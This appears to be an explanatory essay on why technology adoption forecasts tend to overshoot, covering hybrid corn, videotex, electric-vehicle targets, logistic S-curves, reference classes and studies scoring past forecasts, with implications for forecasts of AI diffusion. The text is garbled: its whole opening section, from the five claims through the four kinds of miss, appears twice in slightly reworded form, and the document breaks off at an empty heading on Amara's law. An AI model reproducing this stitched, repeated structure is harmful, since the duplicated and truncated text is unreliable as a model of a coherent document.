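# Why technology adoption forecasts overshoot, and what that implies for forecasts of AI diffusion

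## What an adoption forecast predicts and how it can miss

A technology adoption forecast predicts how many people, firms or tasks will use a technology by a certain date. Companies use these forecasts to decide what to build, governments to decide what to subsidise, and students to choose a trade. Many confident forecasts have been too high. Forecasters announced that people would soon dictate their text, leave translation to machines, consult expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a case) and ride in driverless cars. Most of this happened late, took a different form or has not happened. Forecasters now make similar predictions about AI, and a fair number of these have been too low.

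Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe it as the result of many separate decisions in which people weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. Forecasters usually know the technology well but have to guess at these decisions.

### Five claims that forecasters run together

Someone who says a technology "is coming" may mean any of five things. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) traced how hybrid corn, one of the founding cases in the economics of diffusion, went through all five.

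1. The technology works. The modern way of breeding hybrid corn goes back at least to 1918 and the "double cross" of D. F. Jones.
2. It is on sale. Seed producers brought superior hybrids to the Corn Belt in the early 1930s. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality.
3. People use it. Farmers doubted the new seed and took time to come round, even where they could buy as much as they wanted.
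4. People use it a lot. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time, so the share of farmers who had tried it ran ahead of the share of acreage.
5. It changes output or jobs. Hybrids gave roughly 15 to 20 percent more corn per acre than the older varieties.

Adoption in the strict sense is the share of people, firms or tasks that use the technology, which is distinct from how intensively they use it. After the double cross, a method of breeding hybrid corn, was developed, commercial seed took more than a decade to reach the best corn-growing areas and about a quarter of a century to reach the South. A forecaster in 1918 could therefore have been right that hybrid corn would work but badly wrong about when farmers would plant it.

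The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly separate AI invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them) and adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives an example: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion begins when many law firms use the tool. Each stage needs its own measure. Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. A benchmark score is evidence about methods but only weak evidence about the later stages.

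Forecasters go wrong when they treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and concluded that "People should stop training radiologists now." He went directly from predicting that the technology would work to predicting that it would change jobs. Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades, and adds that the reason does not seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists still outperform machines. If Narayanan is right, Hinton's career advice would have been bad even if his capability forecast had come true on time.

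A more ordinary mistake is to assume that people will buy as many units as manufacturers can build. President Obama wanted a million electric vehicles on American roads by 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy's *One Million Electric Vehicles By 2015* (2011) called the goal achievable, citing manufacturers' plans for a cumulative capacity of more than 1.2 million. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Plug-in Cars by 2015?* reported that a panel convened by Indiana University had considered consumer demand as well as announced production and judged the goal unachievable. The energy secretary later confirmed that the country would fall short, according to Green Car Reports.

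Use and intensity of use come apart just as easily. Narayanan cites figures in which 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Somebody who had predicted the 40 percent exactly would still not have known, to within a factor of seven, how much work the tools touched. The share of users has moved on since then, to 62 percent in May 2026 by the count of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

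The measured adoption rate depends on how users are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of firms from the winter of 2025–26. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms that had adopted it, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs. A forecast of "30 percent of business by 2026" would be about right if it meant the employment-weighted share, but too high if it meant the share of firms.

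### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion tends to follow an S. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again as the technology runs out of people to win over. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is adoption at time t. K is the ceiling, the share of possible users at which adoption levels off. The midpoint m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The growth rate is r, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With r = 0.5 a year, early adoption multiplies by about 1.65 every year, doubling in a little under 17 months. At that rate, adoption takes eight years to climb from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling.

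In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted this curve to the spread of the seed in each state and district, and summarized the differences between places with three numbers: when the spread began, how steep it was and the ceiling where it stopped. Griliches reported in the later paper that by 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted close to 100 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids, while the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent. The percentage gain in yield was nearly the same from place to place, but on poor, dry land an extra 15 or 20 percent of a small harvest did not reliably pay for the seed. Griliches also warned that a ceiling is not fixed, since better hybrids or a better market would raise it, and this is relevant to any product that is still improving.

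Two imaginary technologies both have r = 0.5. One levels off at 80 percent of its possible users and reaches its midpoint in year 10. The other levels off at 20 percent and reaches its midpoint at year 7.2.

| Year | Ceiling 80%, midpoint year 10 | Ceiling 20%, midpoint year 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 16.0% |
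| 15 | 73.9% | 19.6% |

At year 4 the gap between the two products is less than half a percentage point. A survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about one point at that level, which is too large to show which product will become the standard and which will stay niche. By year 15 one product has nearly four times as many users as the other.

The same result holds for other numbers because, long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. An earlier m can then offset a smaller K. With r = 0.5, cutting the ceiling to a quarter and moving the midpoint ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 years, earlier barely changes the early part of the curve. Four years of data can give a decent estimate of r, but almost any ceiling will fit them.

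Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show how general the problem is in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. Growth on a logistic curve equals r × A × (1 − A/K), where r is the growth rate, A is adoption and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so early observations carry almost no information about the ceiling. They also construct a family of S-curves in which the ceiling has no effect on growth until adoption reaches half of it. Below that level, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited, perfect data could not separate them. In a milder test, they drew five noisy points from the run-up to the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from those points, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate. These averages are close to the true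 value, but the researchers had assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They also caution that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger.

Their other worry is that early data come from enthusiasts. If the cautious majority decides on different grounds, forecasters can't predict what it will do from the enthusiasts' behaviour, however well the curve fits.

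Waiting for more data does not help much either, since *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that a fit becomes trustworthy only when most of the growth is over. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) forecasts the market for particle accelerators using four curves with different ceilings, because the final size of the market was unknown.

Forecasts made by mechanically fitting a curve to early adoption data err on the low side. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, and they advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, also warns of a bias towards low ceilings. So when a forecast is far too high, the more likely cause is a ceiling that someone assumed rather than one fitted to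 the data.

Forecasters can easily assume too large a potential market. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, published a long report for the National Science Foundation on teletext (one-way) and videotex (two-way), services that would send text to a television set or a special terminal at home. Education Week (1982) reported its estimate of the potential market as every household with a television or a telephone, more than 98 percent of the country. That is the number of homes that could have connected to the services. *Failed technology futures* (2000), a historical survey of what people once expected information technology to do to traffic, suggests a possible reason for such broad early claims. It argues that sweeping promises that later shrink are a normal part of technical development, because expectations help to shape what people build.

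### Base rates and reference classes

If a forecaster cannot estimate a technology's ceiling from the technology's early data, they need outside information, and the obvious source is past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison, and the base rate is how often some outcome occurred in that set. Suppose 100 past adoption forecasts seem comparable to a new one, and 60 of them were not met by their target dates. The base rate of overprediction is then 60 percent, and someone with no better information should give the new forecast about the same chance of overshooting.

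Counting past cases is easy, but the forecast depends mostly on which cases the forecaster chooses. A forecaster who took Iowa as the model for western Kansas would have put the ceiling for hybrid corn far too high. For videotex, television and the telephone suggested a ceiling near 98 percent. The home computer would have suggested a lower one, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Falling Through the Net* (2000) found one in 51 percent of American households in August 2000. Forecasters in 1982 could not have known that figure, and data on the best reference class are usually not available yet when a forecast is made.

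### Four kinds of miss

An overprediction, meaning a dated forecast of adoption that had not been met by its date, can be one of four things.

The technology may never catch on. The videotex report predicted that citizens would vote from home in regular electronic referenda on routine matters, and Pew Research Center listed this among the predictions that had not come true. Such a judgment is always provisional, because the technology could still catch on.

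Adoption may reach the forecast level late, as with the million electric cars, which the United States did get to after 2015.

A technology may reach fewer users than forecast because its adoption ceiling was low. On the forecast date, a late technology and one with a low ceiling can look alike because both are below the forecast, but they grow at different rates. In the table above, the technology with the 80 percent ceiling is adding about ten percentage points a year at year 10, while the one with the 20 percent ceiling is adding fewer than two.

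The forecast technology may also arrive in another form. Videotex is the best example I know, but only in the sense that the forecast number was right.

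## What an adoption forecast predicts and how it can miss

A forecast of technology adoption is a claim about how many people or firms will use a technology, or for how many tasks, by a certain date. Companies use these forecasts to decide what to build, governments to decide what to subsidise, and students to choose a trade. Many confident forecasts have been too high. Forecasters said that people would soon dictate their text, leave translation to machines, consult expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a case) and ride in driverless cars. Most of these changes came late, took a different form or have not happened. Forecasters now make similar predictions about AI, but a fair number of those have been too low.

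Economists call the spread of a technology through a population its diffusion. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe diffusion as the result of many separate decisions, in which people often weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. A forecaster usually knows the technology well but has to guess what people will decide.

### Five claims that forecasters run together

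Someone who says a technology "is coming" may mean any of five things. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) traced how hybrid corn, one of the founding cases in the economics of diffusion, went through all five.

1. The technology works. The modern way of breeding hybrid corn goes back at least to 1918 and the "double cross" of D. F. Jones.
2. It is on sale. Seed producers brought superior hybrids to the Corn Belt in the early 1930s. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality.
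3. People use it. Farmers doubted the new seed and took time to come round, even where they could buy as much as they wanted.
4. People use it a lot. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time, so the share of farmers who had tried it ran ahead of the share of acreage.
5. It changes output or jobs. Hybrids gave roughly 15 to 20 percent more corn per acre than the older varieties.

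Adoption is the share of people, firms or tasks that use a technology at all. How much adopters use it is a separate quantity, called intensity of use. Commercial hybrid corn seed reached the best corn-growing areas more than a decade after the invention of the double cross, the breeding method that made it practical, and reached the South after about a quarter of a century. A forecaster in 1918 could therefore have been right that hybrid corn would work and still badly wrong about when farmers would adopt it.

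The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them) and adoption. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting many law firms to use the tool. Each stage needs a different measure. Narayanan's slide presentation of the same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. A benchmark score is good evidence that a method works but weak evidence about the later stages.

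Forecasters go wrong when they use evidence for one claim to support a different one. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and urged that "People should stop training radiologists now." He went directly from a forecast about capability to a conclusion about jobs. Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades, and adds that the reason does not seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists still outperform AI. If so, Hinton's career advice would have been bad even if his capability forecast had come true on time.

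A more ordinary mistake is to assume that buyers will want everything manufacturers can build. President Obama set a goal of a million electric vehicles on American roads by 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy's *One Million Electric Vehicles By 2015* (2011) called the goal achievable, citing manufacturers' plans for a cumulative capacity of more than 1.2 million. A panel convened by Indiana University considered consumer demand as well as announced production and judged the goal unachievable, according to IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Plug-in Cars by 2015?* Green Car Reports later reported that the energy secretary had confirmed the country would fall short.

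Use and intensity of use come apart just as easily. Narayanan cites figures in which 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Somebody who had predicted the 40 percent exactly would still not have known, to within a factor of seven, how much work the tools touched. The share of users has moved on since then, to 62 percent in May 2026 by the count in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

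A technology's adoption rate depends on how users are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of firms from the winter of 2025–26. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. The figure rose to 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment, because use is concentrated in large firms. Of the adopters, 57 percent used AI in three or fewer functions, and reductions in employment were rare, at 2 percent. A forecast of "30 percent of business by 2026" would be too high as a share of firms but about right if firms were weighted by employment.

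### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion tends to follow an S. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again as the technology runs out of people to win over. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is adoption at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share of possible users at which adoption levels off. The midpoint m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The growth rate is r, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. With r = 0.5 a year, early adoption multiplies by about 1.65 every year, doubling in a little under 17 months. Adoption takes about eight years to rise from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling.

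Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to the spread of the seed by state and district, summarising the differences between places in three numbers: when the spread began, how steep it was and the ceiling at which it stopped. Griliches reported in the later paper that by 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted close to 100 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids, while the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent. The percentage gain in yield hardly differed from place to place, but on poor, dry land, where harvests were small, a gain of 15 or 20 percent often did not cover the cost of switching. Griliches also warned that better hybrids or a better market would shift the ceiling, which is relevant to any product that is still improving.

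Two imaginary technologies both have r = 0.5. One will level off at 80 percent of its possible users, with its midpoint at year 10, and the other at 20 percent, with its midpoint at year 7.2.

| Year | Ceiling 80%, midpoint year 10 | Ceiling 20%, midpoint year 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 16.0% |
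| 15 | 73.9% | 19.6% |

At year 4, adoption of the two products differs by less than half a percentage point. A survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about one point at that level, so it would be too imprecise to distinguish the product that becomes standard from the one that stays niche. By year 15, the first has nearly four times as many users as the second.

The same thing happens with any pair of ceilings. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth, so an earlier m can offset a smaller K. If the ceiling is cut to a quarter and the midpoint moves earlier by ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 years, the early part of the curve barely changes. Four years of data can therefore give a decent estimate of r, but almost any ceiling will fit them.

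*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) works out how general the problem is. Growth on a logistic curve equals r × A × (1 − A/K), where A is adoption, K is its ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The term in brackets slows growth as adoption approaches the ceiling. While A is small, that term is close to 1, so early observations carry almost no information about the ceiling. The paper also describes a family of S-curves in which growth does not slow at all until adoption reaches half the ceiling. Two such curves that differ only in their ceilings are identical until adoption reaches half the lower ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them.

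They also ran a milder test. They drew five noisy points from the run-up to the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from those points, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate. These averages are less reassuring than they look because the researchers assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They also caution that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger.

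They also worry that early data come from enthusiasts. If the cautious majority decides on different grounds, forecasters can't infer what it will do from the enthusiasts' behaviour, however well the curve fits.

*Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that a fit becomes trustworthy only when most of the growth is over, so waiting does not help much either. The final size of the particle accelerator market was unknown, so *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) presents four curves, each with a different ceiling.

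Mechanically fitting a curve to adoption data tends to produce forecasts that are too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, and they advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, also warns of a bias towards low ceilings. So when a forecast is far too high, the more likely cause is a ceiling that somebody assumed rather than one fitted to the data.

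It is easy to assume too large a potential market. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, reported to the National Science Foundation on teletext (one-way) and videotex (two-way), services that would bring text to a television or special terminal at home. According to Education Week (1982), it estimated the potential market as every household with a television or a telephone, more than 98 percent of the country. That figure counts the homes that could have connected to the services. *Failed technology futures* (2000), a study of past expectations about how information technology would affect traffic, offers a possible reason why early claims are so broad. It argues that sweeping promises that later shrink are a normal part of technical development, because expectations help shape what people build.

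### Base rates and reference classes

If a forecaster cannot estimate a technology's ceiling from its own early data, they need outside information, and the obvious source is past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison, and the base rate is how often some outcome occurred in that set. Suppose 100 past adoption forecasts seem comparable to a new one, and in 60 of them adoption was below the predicted level on the forecast date. The base rate of overprediction is then 60 percent, and someone with no better information should assume the new forecast has about a 60 percent chance of being too high.

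Counting the cases in a reference class is easy, but the forecast depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. A forecaster who took Iowa as the model for western Kansas would have put the ceiling for hybrid corn far too high. For videotex, television and the telephone suggested a ceiling near 98 percent. The home computer would have suggested a lower one, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Falling Through the Net* (2000) found a computer in 51 percent of American households in August 2000. But that figure didn't exist in 1982, and data on the best reference class are often unavailable when the forecast is made.

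### Four kinds of miss

An overprediction is a dated forecast that adoption failed to meet by its date. It can come about in four ways.

The technology may never catch on. The videotex report predicted that citizens would vote from home in regular electronic referenda on routine matters. Pew Research Center lists this among the predictions that missed or have yet to become common. A judgment of "never" is always provisional, since the technology may still catch on.

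Adoption may reach the forecast level late, as with the million electric cars, which the United States did get to after 2015.

A technology may end up smaller than forecast because its adoption ceiling was low. On the forecast date, a late technology and a small one can look alike because both are below the forecast, but they grow at different rates. At year 10, the imaginary technology with the 80 percent ceiling is adding ten percentage points a year, while the one with the 20 percent ceiling is adding fewer than two.

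A forecast can also get the number of adopters and the uses about right but name the wrong technology. On The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly recalls a newspaper summary of the 1982 report, which forecast that 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, and asks whether that forecast failed. Videotex never caught on in the United States, which Pew Research Center attributes to slow speeds and a lack of common standards. But the report predicted that people would use it for messages, information and shopping, as they later did with the internet, and in August 2000, 41.5 percent of households had internet access, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

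These categories sort forecasts, not inventions. In his book on failed inventions, which Physics World reviewed, the scientist Vaclav Smil has one class for those that proved problematic. An invention in that class may have met every adoption forecast made for it.

Which kind of forecast error matters most depends on the decision. A five-year delay can ruin a company that borrowed to build a factory, but it hardly matters to a student choosing a forty-year career, who should worry about the ceiling on adoption instead. A low ceiling is tolerable for a firm that sells to the niche, but a serious problem for a ministry that has rebuilt a whole service around the product. Where the need is real but the product may be wrong, it makes sense to plan around the need and avoid long commitments to one version of the product. In 1982, for example, newspapers were right to prepare for readers getting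 their news on a screen but wrong to buy videotex terminals. If the technology never arrives, the damage depends on how much the decision staked on it and whether any of that can be recovered.

How often have adoption forecasts overshot, and why did people take up technologies more slowly than forecasters expected? How far can we use that record to correct current AI forecasts, many of which have already proved too low?

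## How often past technology forecasts came true

Researchers who scored old technology forecasts have found between 12 and 89 percent of them correct. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the spread comes from what counts as correct. A forecast that tank shells will be laser-guided by 2020 comes true if one army has built a working shell by then, while a forecast that a technology will transform the economy comes true only if it has millions of buyers. Researchers have mostly tested whether a technology exists, because that is easier to find out than how many people use it.

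### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations that they called very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate the forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

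The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to the home, and some of its lowest to human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50 percent or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and aerospace.

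Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that responsible opinion gave each innovation a "great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree about 90 to 95 percent of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asks whether they meant that 90 or more of the 100 would come true. Kahn and Wiener disclaimed any attempt to predict, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17 and 83 percent each. If the first 100 were more likely than those, they must have given each a probability above 83 percent. If "great likelihood" instead meant something like 65 to 90 percent, they were still too confident, but by less. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge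 question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

It is harder to say whether 45 percent is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same 100 items. The figure is similar to the result of an older study, Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that adoption and jobs are harder to forecast than the technology.

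### Working systems and large markets

Military forecasts have scored much higher. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast counted as fully true if somebody in any developed country had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

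That is one of three figures that Kott and Perconti drew from the same data. Of the 81 forecasts, 66 (81 percent) were at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that had since advanced and was still attracting investment. In a 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, they put the result at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

The 89 percent test is very lenient. In 2018 the US Navy was still developing its rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives, so rail guns would have looked like a promising direction to a forecaster. The Navy cancelled the program in 2021, after spending about $500 million over fifteen years, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026). The barrels wore out too fast and the ships could not supply enough power.

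Kott and Perconti deliberately left adoption out. Armies often buy a new weapon only when a war makes it necessary, and they did not want to mark down a technology forecast because of politics. They advise other researchers to do the same, arguing that measuring adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". That is reasonable for planning a research budget. But market and competitive conditions are most of what an adoption forecast has to get right, and a score of 0.76 for existence gives almost no information about them.

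Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used a much harder test. Each year MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picks ten "breakthrough" technologies that it expects to have a profound impact on the economy. Funk took the 40 picks from 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 and looked up their market sizes, mostly for 2015. Seven, including "universal translation", were too vague to measure. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen, including nanowires and cell-phone viruses, had sales below $100 million.

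Four out of 33 is 12 percent, but that figure is imprecise because there are so few cases. If the 33 were a random sample from a long run of similar picks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 5 to 27 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because all the picks came from the editors of one magazine over five years, and those editors probably made the same kind of mistake more than once.

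The success rate depends on the threshold at least as much as on the sample size. Lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $100 million raises the number of picks that pass from 12 of 33 (36 percent) to 19 (58 percent). Funk also had to match each pick to a market. He searched for "big data" in place of data mining and "smart grid" in place of power grid control, so two of his four big successes depend on a generous reading of what the editors meant.

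The share of forecasts that came true also depends on when they are scored. Of the picks Funk could measure, six of nine from 2001 had passed $1 billion by 2015, compared with none of eight from 2005. The editors may have chosen worse in 2005, but those picks had also had less time to grow. Funk doubts that more time would help them, and argues that a forecast that takes more than ten or fifteen years to come true is of little use to anyone deciding what to fund or study.

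One of the 2001 picks was natural language processing, which lets computers handle ordinary speech and writing. Funk put its market at between $1 billion and $5 billion, so it counted as a miss, and in 2015 it looked like a modest disappointment. The field has since produced today's chatbots, and somebody scoring the list now would probably call it the best of the forty picks. That success still came too late for an investor who bought in 2001 and needed the money back by 2011.

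Business forecasters have done somewhat better than the magazine, at least on an easier test. *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (Schnaars and Berenson, 1986) reviewed forecasts of growth markets that the American business press published in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that roughly half had failed. Schnaars blamed the failures mainly on forecasters who were enamored with the technology and did not ask what it offered customers for its price.

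### Getting the date right

A forecast can also be right about the event and wrong about the year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this test, about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those looking eleven years or more ahead. Extrapolating numerical data was the most accurate method for predicting when an event would happen, and consulting experts was the most accurate for predicting whether it would happen at all.

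In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, applied the same 30 percent rule to 16 well-known documents that looked at least ten years ahead. Of their 128 technology forecasts, 47 passed, or 37 percent, compared with 14 percent of the long-range forecasts in the earlier study. Because the rule was the same and the teams overlapped, the difference must come largely from which documents they scored. Within Mullins's set, a 1972 NASA study that extended measured trends got 19 of 28 right, and a 1964 RAND study that polled experts got 11 of 61.

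Expert forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time under this rule, and Mullins estimated that random guesses at a date would succeed 21 percent of the time. With 58 cases, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beats guessing, but the test does not support this for expert opinion. It could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method is better.

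Mullins also gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Almost all of the collections contain many more forecasts that a technology will exist than forecasts that it will be widely adopted.

The exception is TechCast, a long-running project that asks experts for the year when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrial countries. Kott and Perconti report its average error as "+3/-1 years" at a ten-year horizon. That would be remarkably accurate, but the project checked its own forecasts, apparently by asking experts whether the technology had reached 30 percent.

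### Who keeps the score

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has graded his own predictions more publicly. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in detail, including a prediction that people would create most text by dictation. He later judged 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 94 percent. The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a longer self-assessment, covers 147 predictions for 2009, of which he judged 127 correct, or 86 percent.

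Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. Nine volunteers Armstrong recruited directly rated 42 percent of the statements they looked at as true or weakly true, and 46 percent as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30 percent as true or weakly true and 57 percent as false or weakly false. Each group found a little over 10 percent impossible to decide.

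Some of the gap between 86 percent and 30 percent comes from vanity, and some from how the predictions were counted. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method counted this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would stay as they were. Splitting predictions can also lower the score, because when several depend on one that failed, the same mistake is counted several times.

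Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers assessed 105 statements in 2020 and rated about half of them flatly false. They were unanimous on only five, which they rated false and which all concerned three-dimensional images or virtual reality. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

That last result points to a weakness in every percentage quoted so far, since they all count easy predictions as much as hard ones. In *futurist predictions*, a review of several forecasters' records, the programmer Dan Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, which Caplan earned mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad bets. Armstrong argues that even 30 percent is far better than chance for statements as specific as Kurzweil's. That may be right, but nobody has worked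 out what score chance would produce.

| Who scored | What they scored | What counted as success | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Expert panel says it arrived | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | A working system exists | 76% (average score) |
| Armstrong | 172 of Kurzweil's statements about 2009 | Volunteers say true or weakly true | 42% or 30% |
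| Schnaars and Berenson | Growth markets, 1960s and 1970s | The market grew as forecast | about half |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, 10 or more years ahead | Happened close to the forecast date | 37% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | Happened close to the forecast date | 14% |
| Funk | 33 "breakthroughs" picked in 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion by 2015 | 12% |

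The most relevant base rates for an adoption forecast are in the rows that involve sales or dates, which range from 12 percent to about half. These rates do not measure overprediction exactly, because a forecast can fail the date test if the event came too early, and a technology can fail the $10 billion test even if nobody forecast that it would reach $10 billion. They do support giving a forecast that names both a large market and a date well under even odds, unless there is a specific reason to think it more likely.

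In several of the collections, forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than the rest. Albright found that about 80 percent of them came true, against 50 percent or less in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for guns, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright attributes the difference to steady improvements in the power and cost of electronics, which were already visible in 1967 and gave forecasters a reliable trend to extend. AI belongs to the better-predicted group, but most of that group's advantage comes from forecasts that something would exist, and it may not carry over to forecasts of how many people would use it.

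### Amara's law

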